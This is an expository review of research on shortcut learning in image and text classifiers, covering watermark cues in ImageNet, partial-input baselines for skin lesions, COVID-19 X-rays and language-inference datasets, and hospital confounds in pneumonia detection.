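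Some carton pictures also have a small mark in Latin letters at the bottom right, from the trading site Alibaba. When Anders and colleagues added it to the validation pictures, accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that cropping may have removed the mark from most pictures during training. For example, cropping a 256-pixel square to its central 224 pixels removes 16 pixels from every side. If they are right, preparing pictures can remove a cue as well as create one, as padding created one in the aeroplane pictures. Another possible explanation is that the mark is a poor sign of a carton because it also appears in many other classes. The test doesn't show which explanation matters more.

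### A watermark on every test picture

To measure how much the lettering matters, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W, a copy of the ImageNet validation set with a watermark on every picture. The watermark is the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times in half-transparent white. It starts at the left edge, two fifths of the way down. The six characters are 36 pixels high and the pictures are 224 by 224 pixels, so the line runs across nearly the whole width. Only the watermark differs from the original pictures, which makes ImageNet-W a cue intervention on about 50,000 pictures.

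With the watermark added, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons, the one class the watermark correctly indicates, rose from 48% to 88%. The average probability it gave to "carton" over all the pictures rose from 0.07% to 7.6%. Together, these results are strong evidence that ResNet-50 uses the watermark as a sign of a carton.

But the shortcut to "carton" probably doesn't account for the whole drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by almost 27 points, but if the average probability of "carton" is 7.6%, at most about 15% of the pictures can have a carton probability above one half. The other mistakes must be carton predictions with a probability of one half or less, or predictions of other wrong classes. The watermark also covers part of each picture, which could cause mistakes without any shortcut.

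Li and colleagues also tried other lettering on ResNet-50, which helps to separate these effects:

| Lettering | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in carton accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| Chinese, the numerals one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
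| Latin alphabet, a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |

English and Arabic lettering lowered accuracy by several points but hardly improved recognition of cartons. That part of the loss seems to come from having any writing across the picture. Chinese, Japanese and Korean lettering improved recognition of cartons much more, even where it lowered overall accuracy less.

The paper concludes that the presence of a watermark matters and not its content. This seems right if "content" refers to the word's meaning, since the same word in English has much less effect, but the look of the characters clearly matters. The researchers suspect that complex shapes look more like the factory names than simple numerals do. They chose the version with the largest effect for ImageNet-W, so the fall to 49.4% is close to a worst case.

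### Other architectures and web-scale data

Li and colleagues ran the test on more than 30 models. Some are vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of square patches. Others were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. CLIP, for instance, learns by matching pictures from the web with their accompanying text. It can then choose an ImageNet class name for a picture without training on ImageNet's labels.

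| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy without watermark | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in carton accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| RegNet | ImageNet | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 |
| RegNet (SEER) | 1 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 83.3% | −6.5 | +18 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
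| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 400 million from the web, with text | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 2 billion from the web, with text | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

Transformers lost much less accuracy than ResNet-50, but their carton accuracy rose almost as much. They apparently learned the same cue, but it overrode less of the other evidence in the picture. More data also seems to help. The cleanest comparison is between the two RegNet models, which share an architecture. The one pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures lost less than half as much accuracy as the other, though its training method also differed.

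Li and colleagues conclude that the watermark shortcut affects nearly every modern vision model, including CLIP. They also found watermarked pictures of cartons in LAION, the public collection of web images used to train some versions of CLIP, which would explain where those versions learned the shortcut. But LAION is so large that we can infer little from a few examples about how strongly watermarks and cartons are linked in it.

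The evidence for CLIP is weaker than for ResNet-50. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a 12-point rise is only six pictures. Over the whole validation set, the watermark raised the smaller CLIP model's average probability of "carton" by only 0.01 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set with ten pictures per class, that model recognised no more cartons with the watermark than without it. CLIP loses a few points when a picture has writing on it, but there is little sign that it mistakes many other things for cartons.

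### Which classes respond to lettering

Classes other than cartons were also affected. *Mark My Words* tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet, an early deep network, to transformers. The researchers took 998 pictures, roughly one for each class, and made four copies of each, adding a random string of seven characters at a random position. The strings used either Arabic numerals or the 20 most common characters of the Chinese, Latin or Hindi script.

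They then asked how well each of the network's 1,000 class scores separates pictures with lettering from pictures without it. The measure, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen picture with lettering gets a higher score than a randomly chosen picture without it:

A = P(score with lettering > score without lettering)

When A is 0.5, the score contains no information about the lettering. When A is 1, every picture with lettering scores above every picture without it, and when A is 0, the reverse is true. The researchers used d = max(A, 1 − A) to count both directions as sensitivity.

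Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect. Besides "carton", the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no special connection with writing. For the other scripts, the most responsive classes were ones where writing is a sensible clue, such as "web site" and "book jacket". The effect of Chinese characters is therefore probably due to a shortcut. In GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to them. Some scores consistently fell when the characters appeared.

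The researchers added the lettering themselves, so these results come from interventions. However, they measure changes in the network's class scores, not in the labels it assigns. If lettering raises the score for "broom" a little in every picture, A can be high even though the network never mislabels anything as a broom. A class can therefore be among the 285 sensitive ones without having any false detections.

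The team also tested the networks' internal features, the numbers that the last layer combines into class scores. Several networks, including GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161, had features that detected Chinese lettering almost perfectly (d above 0.95). Engineers often keep these features when they adapt a network to a new task and retrain only the last layer. Depending on the new data, the retrained layer may then rely on a lettering detector that is irrelevant to the task.

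### Models trained without labels

Newer image models often learn without class labels. These models, called encoders, turn each picture into a list of numbers, its representation, and training encourages similar representations for pictures that belong together. A small classifier trained on top of an encoder can then handle a particular task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether encoders already have shortcuts before they are used for a task.

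The encoder produces no class score to explain, so the audit used BiLRP to explain similarity instead. This method extends layer-wise relevance propagation to two pictures at once and divides the similarity of their representations among pairs of regions, one from each picture. If the encoder represents two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because both have the same lettering in a corner, the pair formed by those two corners gets a high value.

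CLIP matched two images of garbage trucks by the logo in their lower left corners, while two other encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched them by the trucks. To test whether the logo matters, the researchers trained a classifier on CLIP's representations to tell apart eight kinds of truck, then inserted a logo into every test picture. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Inserting the logo tests its effect directly, but the classifier still labelled most pictures correctly.

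On pictures of 16 kinds of fish, SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the people holding or surrounding the fish and largely ignored the fish. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. The selected pictures may simply have been harder, but this is less likely because a network trained with labels was generally more stable across such changes to the test set.

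The paper attributes these shortcuts to the training tasks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and they can often do that using a person in the middle. CLIP learns to match pictures with text, and writing in a picture is often a good clue to its caption. On this account, some shortcuts come from what training rewards, and more pictures would not remove them.

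Kauffmann and colleagues found that PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, also responds to text in images. They trained a classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two sources. Averaged over the two classes, its accuracy was 88.6%. It made no mistakes on X-rays from the American National Institutes of Health, none of which showed COVID-19. In the other source, a GitHub collection with both kinds of X-ray, it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without the disease. The similarity maps showed that PubMedCLIP matched X-rays of COVID-19 patients by the text printed on them. The error rates are consistent with the maps, but neither involved editing an X-ray, so other differences between the two collections could explain some of the false alarms.

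### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoided heatmap methods by using a property of transformers. A transformer can process a picture with a patch missing, so there is no need to paint over the patch with grey or noise. Their transformers cut each picture into 196 patches. For every patch k, the researchers left it out and recorded how far the probability of the right class fell:

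Δₖ = p(all patches) − p(all patches except k)

One of their measures is like the context ratio for the horse and aeroplane classifiers, but it divides the largest Δₖ outside the object's box by the largest inside it, instead of using averages. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

They compared three transformers with the same architecture. One learned from labels from the start, while DINO and MAE first learned from pictures alone. On the 26,317 pictures that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the model that learned from labels from the start, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The way a model learns therefore affects how much it relies on things outside the object.

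In some pictures with high ratios, the most influential patches covered a watermark. Leaving out a patch is an intervention, so the effect on those pictures is real. But Kang and colleagues identified the watermarks by looking at selected examples, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

A high ratio also often reflects reasonable use of context rather than a shortcut. The classes with the highest averages included "space bar", "ping-pong ball" and "puck", which are all tiny objects, and a keyboard is a good reason to expect a space bar. The measure can also miss shortcuts. If a carton fills most of the picture, the lettering across its middle lies inside the bounding box and counts as part of the object. If a watermark covers several patches, leaving out one of them may change little because the network can still use the others.

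### CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2

More recently, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, compared CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, three encoders that engineers still build on. They trained small classifiers on each encoder's representations and tested them on pictures with and without a text watermark. CLIP and SigLIP learn from pictures paired with text, whereas DINOv2 learns from pictures alone. The paper describes CLIP and SigLIP as sensitive to text and reports that DINOv2 is robust to watermarks.

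This comparison also uses an intervention, because every watermarked picture has an exact copy without the watermark. But the researchers limited it to ten classes and chose the most harmful combinations of watermark and class, so we can't use it to estimate how often a typical watermark would cause a mistake.

A simple linear detector also found the watermark in SigLIP's representations. For one combination of watermark and class, its F1 score was 0.97, where 1 would mean that it found every watermark and raised no false alarms. SigLIP's representations therefore contain clear information about the watermark, which each classifier built on them may or may not use.

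The contrast with DINOv2 fits Kauffmann and colleagues' explanation that training an encoder to match pictures with text teaches it to respond to writing, but the three encoders also differ in size and training data. A model trained on pictures alone can still rely on the watermark. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v3, which learns from ImageNet pictures without their labels. With a classifier trained on top, it lost 20.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet-W, and its carton accuracy rose by 44 points, a slightly larger rise than for the ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start.

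## Training with the subject removed: image borders alone and half of a text pair

Kang and colleagues removed single patches from the pictures they gave to trained models. For a partial-input baseline, researchers instead remove the whole subject from every example before training. A picture of a skin lesion with the lesion blacked out should reveal little about the diagnosis, and one sentence of a pair should reveal little about how the two are related. Researchers have run this experiment on both images and text, and in both cases the models often scored well above chance.

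Researchers can run the experiment without a heatmap and without suspecting a particular cue beforehand. But the result means little unless they compare it with the score a model would get by guessing and the score of a model that receives the whole input.

### Skin pictures without the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, used 2,594 close-up photographs from the ISIC Archive, a public collection of skin images. The task was to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from two harmless kinds of lesion. They trained and tested a deep network on four versions of the pictures:

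- the whole picture
- the lesion blacked out, with its outline still visible
- a black box over the lesion, which hides the outline but not the approximate size
- a black box of at least 250 by 250 pixels in a picture of 299 by 299, which usually covers about 70% of it

AUC here measures how well the network's score separates melanomas from harmless lesions. It was 86.3% on whole pictures, 71.1% with the largest boxes, and 50%, the same as guessing, when the researchers blacked out every picture completely.

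The paper points out that this is better than the 67% that 157 German dermatologists achieved in another study. The comparison isn't fair, because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 pictures, and the network had trained on labelled pictures from the collection it was tested on.

*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), a follow-up study, makes it possible to check whether the network diagnosed cancer from the background. The researchers replaced everything around the lesion with the average of the training pictures, so that all backgrounds were the same, and trained the network again.

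| What the picture shows | AUC, original background | AUC, identical backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion and surroundings | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Box over the lesion | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Box over about 70% of the picture | 71.1% | 59.8% |

In the last two rows of the right-hand column, the pictures differ almost only in the size, shape and position of the box. The network still did better than chance, probably because melanomas tend to be larger and need larger boxes. So even the largest boxes did not remove all the medical information, and nearly half of the 21 points above chance may not come from the background. The drop from 71.1% to 59.8% is better evidence that the background matters.

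The researchers also looked for the cue by labelling every picture by hand for seven candidates, such as rulers, ink marks, hair and dark corners, but found only modest correlations with the diagnosis. The network may combine several weak cues, but they think it more likely that it uses differences between cameras that people can't see. They also say the skin around a lesion might contain some real diagnostic information. A partial-input baseline can show that something in the remaining input predicts the label without identifying what it is.

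### X-rays without the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. Most took their COVID-19 X-rays from one small public collection and the others from elsewhere. One such study reported 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 patients and 50 healthy people, but the healthy X-rays were all from a collection of children's images, so a network could have done well by telling children from adults.

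Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested how easily a network can recognise which collection an X-ray came from. They scaled each X-ray to 360 pixels on its shorter side, blacked out a central square of 300 by 300 pixels, which hides most of the lungs, and trained AlexNet to identify the source of each image. The four sources were the COVID-19 collection, with 144 X-rays, and three much larger collections.

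With most of the lungs hidden, the network separated the COVID-19 collection from the other three with AUCs of 0.93, 0.99 and 0.99, where 0.5 would be guessing. The researchers then evened out the contrast and cropped the pictures to similar proportions, in case the network was relying on those differences, but the AUCs were still between 0.92 and 0.97. For comparison, they cite a well-known network that got 0.76 when it used whole X-rays to separate pneumonia patients from healthy people, which is a different and harder task. They report no score for recognising the source from whole X-rays, but it would presumably be higher, since the black square also hides some signs of where a picture came from.

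The high AUCs make the network look more reliable than it was. It correctly identified only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 X-rays. The AUCs were high mostly because it rarely misclassified pictures from the large collections as COVID-19.

In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate the COVID-19 collection from two of the others and tested it against the third. The AUC was 0.68 and 0.62 for two of the collections, and about 0.4 for the children's X-rays. The network had apparently learned to recognise the two collections it trained on, and the children's X-rays resembled neither of them. This is a bad sign for the published classifiers, which later did poorly on X-rays from other hospitals. The experiment shows that those classifiers could have reached high scores without using the lungs, but it doesn't show that they ignored them.

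### Blank patches of background

Removing the centre of a picture leaves a lot of scenery, but Lior Shamir and his colleagues kept only a small, apparently blank piece of background from each picture. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) reports that classifiers using these pieces beat chance on every collection the group tested. In one experiment on standard face collections, the pieces contained no part of the face or hair, but the classifier still identified people far more often than chance.

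The effect was larger for objects photographed under controlled conditions. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) names COIL-20, COIL-100 and NEC Animals as examples, and contrasts them with ImageNet, whose pictures come from the web. A plain backdrop doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. If all the pictures of one object come from a single session, they may share the same light and camera settings, which can leave traces in a patch that looks empty to a person. ImageNet's pictures come from many photographers, so such traces are less likely to match the labels.

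*Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) uses a different design. The researchers trained networks on whole agricultural pictures and then tested them, without retraining, on 20-by-20-pixel patches from the corners and the centre. A high score on the corners would show that a model trained on whole pictures can use the background. A low score would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to enlarge each patch more than tenfold to fit the network, and the networks had never trained on similar images.

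### Half of a sentence pair

The language version of the experiment uses natural language inference, the same task as the MNLI sentence pairs that Ravuru and Srivastava searched for word patterns. Each pair consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis, and is labeled entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 pairs. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

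| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are at least three people on a loading dock." |
| Contradiction | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." |
| Neutral | "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." |

Paid online workers wrote these hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise, usually a photo caption, and wrote one sentence for each label. Workers who wrote many of these sentences developed habits. For an entailment, they made something vaguer, replacing a dog with an animal or an exact number with "at least". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or cause that the caption didn't mention. For a contradiction, they added "not" or "nobody", or wrote that the person was asleep, which conflicts with almost any activity. Hypotheses that mention cats also tend to be contradictions, probably because so many of the captions are about dogs.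 The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample entailment also replaced dogs with animals and a field with the outdoors.

Each sentence follows the worker's instructions, and the problem, which the researchers call an annotation artefact, appears only across the whole collection. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, counted how often hypotheses containing a given word have each label. All 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, and so were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". No single word is common enough to reveal most of the labels, but many words help predict them, and so does sentence length. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

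Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. The best of three models that received both sentences got 86.5%. On MNLI, which draws on more varied texts, the hypothesis-only classifier got about 53%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label and 77% for the best model that received both sentences.

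Poliak and colleagues used a neural network instead and tried it on ten collections. These are seven of them:

| Collection | How people made the pairs | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best published full-input model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SciTail | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 60.0% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
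| SICK | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| SPR | Program converted older data | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| FN+ | Program converted older data | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.5% |
| DPR | Program converted older data | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

The gains were largest where workers wrote the hypotheses, which supports the explanation based on their habits. But hypotheses made by a program can also contain patterns that reveal the label. In FN+, a program made some of the false hypotheses by swapping in an unsuitable word, which often made the sentence ungrammatical. The network seems to have learned to label ungrammatical sentences as false.

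In SPR, by contrast, many hypotheses state that someone or something was sentient, which a reader can judge without the premise because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. The hypothesis-only model beat the best published full-input model on SPR, partly by using such facts. A high partial-input score can therefore come from background knowledge, which designers may not mind a model using.

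Hypotheses written by language models contain clues to the label similar to those in hypotheses written by people. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do better than always guessing the most common label when language models wrote the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did better on another language model's than on SNLI's, which people wrote, so hypotheses from different language models may share patterns that human-written ones lack.

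### What a high or low score leaves open

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that receive both sentences use the telltale words. They divided each test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. On SNLI, the three full-input models got 92% to 93% of the easy pairs right but only 69% to 73% of the hard ones. They concluded that the models rely heavily on artefacts.

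The models probably relied on these cues to some extent, but the gap is weaker evidence of this than it looks. The easy pairs could also be easier for other reasons, for example because sleeping really does conflict with running. A model that used only the hypothesis-only classifier's cues would get every hard pair wrong, so a model that gets 70% of them right must also be using something else.

Testing more directly whether the full model uses a cue requires changing the examples. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), researchers usually write new examples in which the cue no longer works, as in the HANS test set, or test on examples from workers whose writing was not in the training data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a 2022 proposal by Srikanth and Rudinger to use edited pairs to test whether full-input models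 neglect the premise. Ravuru and Srivastava's rewrites are a similar test.

A low score is at least as easy to misread. In the DPR row above, the hypothesis-only model gained nothing, but neither did the full-input models, so the result says little about how good the collection is. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a worse case. They put one code word into each premise and another into each hypothesis, so that only the combination gives away the label:

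| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so a model that reads only the premise or only the hypothesis learns nothing about the label from its code word. A model that reads both can use the two code words to label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

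A milder effect occurs in real data. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT model the last noun of the premise as well, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs it had got wrong. With the noun "camera", for instance, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it. The full-input model reached 88.3%, so one noun closed a quarter of the gap between the hypothesis-only and full-input models.

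For the same reason, designers can't clean a collection just by deleting whatever a partial-input model gets right. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting every contradiction with the word "no" would leave "no" mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, making the word a new cue. SWAG is a multiple-choice collection whose wrong answers were chosen to fool a group of simple classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT, a stronger model that read the whole input, then solved it easily.

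### Questions about missing pictures

Current models answer questions about pictures, so the obvious test is to ask the question and leave out the picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks, without telling the models that the picture was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. For three of the benchmarks, the paper gives counts from which we can work out the scores of two of the models:

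| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1, without and with pictures | Gemini-3-Pro, without and with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 44%, 62% | 32%, 69% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 44%, 66% | 38%, 78% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 48%, 76% | 45%, 81% |

The share of accuracy kept without the pictures overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy on MicroVQA, but only 57% of the part above chance. Asadi and colleagues write that every model scored more without the pictures than it gained from them, but by these counts Gemini-3-Pro gained more from the pictures on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Still, these models could answer many of the questions from the text, and a benchmark score alone doesn't show how much they use the pictures.

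These models had not trained on a version of the benchmark with the pictures removed, so this isn't quite the experiment from 2018. They may have used patterns in the wording, general medical knowledge or test questions that had leaked into their training data. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when researchers told it there was no picture and asked for a best guess, so the usual way of checking for text-only answers may miss some of them.

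Asadi and colleagues also ran the stricter experiment, training a small text-only language model (3 billion parameters) on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On a held-out test set, it outperformed every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that many of the benchmark's answers can be predicted from patterns in its wording. It isn't evidence that the leading models use these patterns, and their lower scores suggest that they don't use them fully.

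The researchers cleaned three benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the picture, which left only about a quarter of the questions. Much of this loss may be due to luck, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a method that helps distinguish patterns in a benchmark's questions from knowledge a model already has. The method splits the questions into parts, trains a model on the text of all but one part, and tests it on the remaining part. If the model scores much higher than it does without this training, the questions share a pattern. Training raised the score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, both of which use questions generated from templates.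 It helped little on MMMU, a benchmark of academic questions, although GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the picture. This suggests that models answer MMMU questions mostly from what they already know, and that editing the wording would do little to prevent this.

A model can also learn something useful from questions without pictures. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), researchers trained a small vision-language model on geometry problems by rewarding right answers. When they left the diagrams out of training but included them in the test, accuracy still rose by 13.7 points, more than half of the gain from training with diagrams. If the model had only learned to guess from the wording, it should have improved about as much on a test without diagrams, but there it gained less than 5 points.

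## Testing where the cue no longer helps: new hospitals, marked skin and rewritten sentences

Partial-input baselines don't show whether a model that receives the whole input uses the same cues. Testing the model on data where those cues no longer help is a more direct check. Medical researchers often use X-rays from another hospital, and language researchers write new sentences.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

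For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a deep network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

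Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%), partly because most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore do well without examining the lungs. Suppose a cue appears in a share p of the pictures with the disease and a share q of the others. A rule that uses only this cue has

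AUC = ½ + (p − q)/2

About 92% of the test X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without it. A rule that predicts pneumonia for every X-ray from Mount Sinai, and for no others, would therefore have an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated the exact figure as 0.861.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue is a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the corners would not have hidden which hospital an X-ray came from.

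The pneumonia network seems to have used this information. Its AUC was 0.931 on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai ones alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. Information about the hospital helps only when the test mixes hospitals. Much of the apparent fall in Indiana therefore comes from losing this advantage, and the network may have detected pneumonia from the lungs as well there as at the first two hospitals. Networks trained on a single hospital scored lower in Indiana than this one did, with AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756, though the margins of error are wide.

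To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five per cent of the patients in every group had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
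| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the familiar hospitals. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a cue. The last column suggests that uneven training data also made them worse at reading lungs, but this is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence intervals for the balanced group (0.645 to 0.819) and the most uneven one (0.552 to 0.730) also overlap.

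Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

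Networks can also predict things from X-rays that no doctor would look for there. Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer, and reported AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the heatmaps for the bean predictions were spurious. We can suspect a shortcut here even without testing at a second hospital, since a knee presumably doesn't show what a person eats. Beer is less clear, because drinking habits vary with sex and age, which do leave traces in a knee, so a network could predict them from real anatomy.

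### COVID-19 X-rays and swapped markers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated the kind of training data behind many early COVID-19 detectors. They took positive X-rays from a public GitHub collection of 408 images and negative ones from the NIH, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label. A network trained on this data did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but its performance fell by half on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

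They then trained on the Spanish X-rays and tested on the original sources. Performance again dropped sharply, even though the positive and negative Spanish X-rays came from the same region and were published by the same research team. The two groups still weren't equivalent, because the negative X-rays came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the collection periods differed.

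The drop remained when the researchers counted only Spanish patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 to a radiologist. They checked this because the Spanish cases may have been harder to recognise. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs, whereas many of the GitHub pictures came from scientific publications, which probably favour clear cases. The drop also occurred with simpler networks.

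For their most direct evidence, the researchers swapped the left-or-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's probability of COVID-19. In the positive picture the log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by nearly 280. In the negative picture they rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds in the positive picture as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised them as much in the negative one.

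The heatmaps had also highlighted the shoulders, which sit higher in the positive X-rays. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the upper corners raised the log odds by 6.57, again more than nearly all the random patches did.

These numbers come from individual pictures, and a large change in odds need not change the label. If the initial odds are one in a billion, a millionfold increase only raises them to one in a thousand. But given the control, it is hard to dismiss the effect as a reaction to editing in general. Together with the drop in Spain, these results make a stronger case against the network than the drop alone.

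### What a new hospital can't tell us

A network's performance can drop without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set it had trained with and 0.67 on the other. The sets covered overlapping periods, but the second ended almost a year later, in January 2022, so the patients, the virus or the treatment may have changed. If the second set had come from another hospital, readers might have attributed the drop to that hospital's markers.

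A good score at a new hospital can also be misleading, because some shortcuts still work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed from front to back or back to front, at hospitals they weren't trained on. If COVID-19 patients differ from other patients in these ways at both the training hospital and the new one, a network can use the difference at both. The researchers therefore suspect that some of the performance the networks kept in Spain was also due to shortcuts.

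*RoentMod* lists medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes among the well-established causes of shortcuts in medical imaging. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network that only detects tubes would find many collapsed lungs at any hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that it might miss patients in an emergency department who haven't had a tube inserted yet, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

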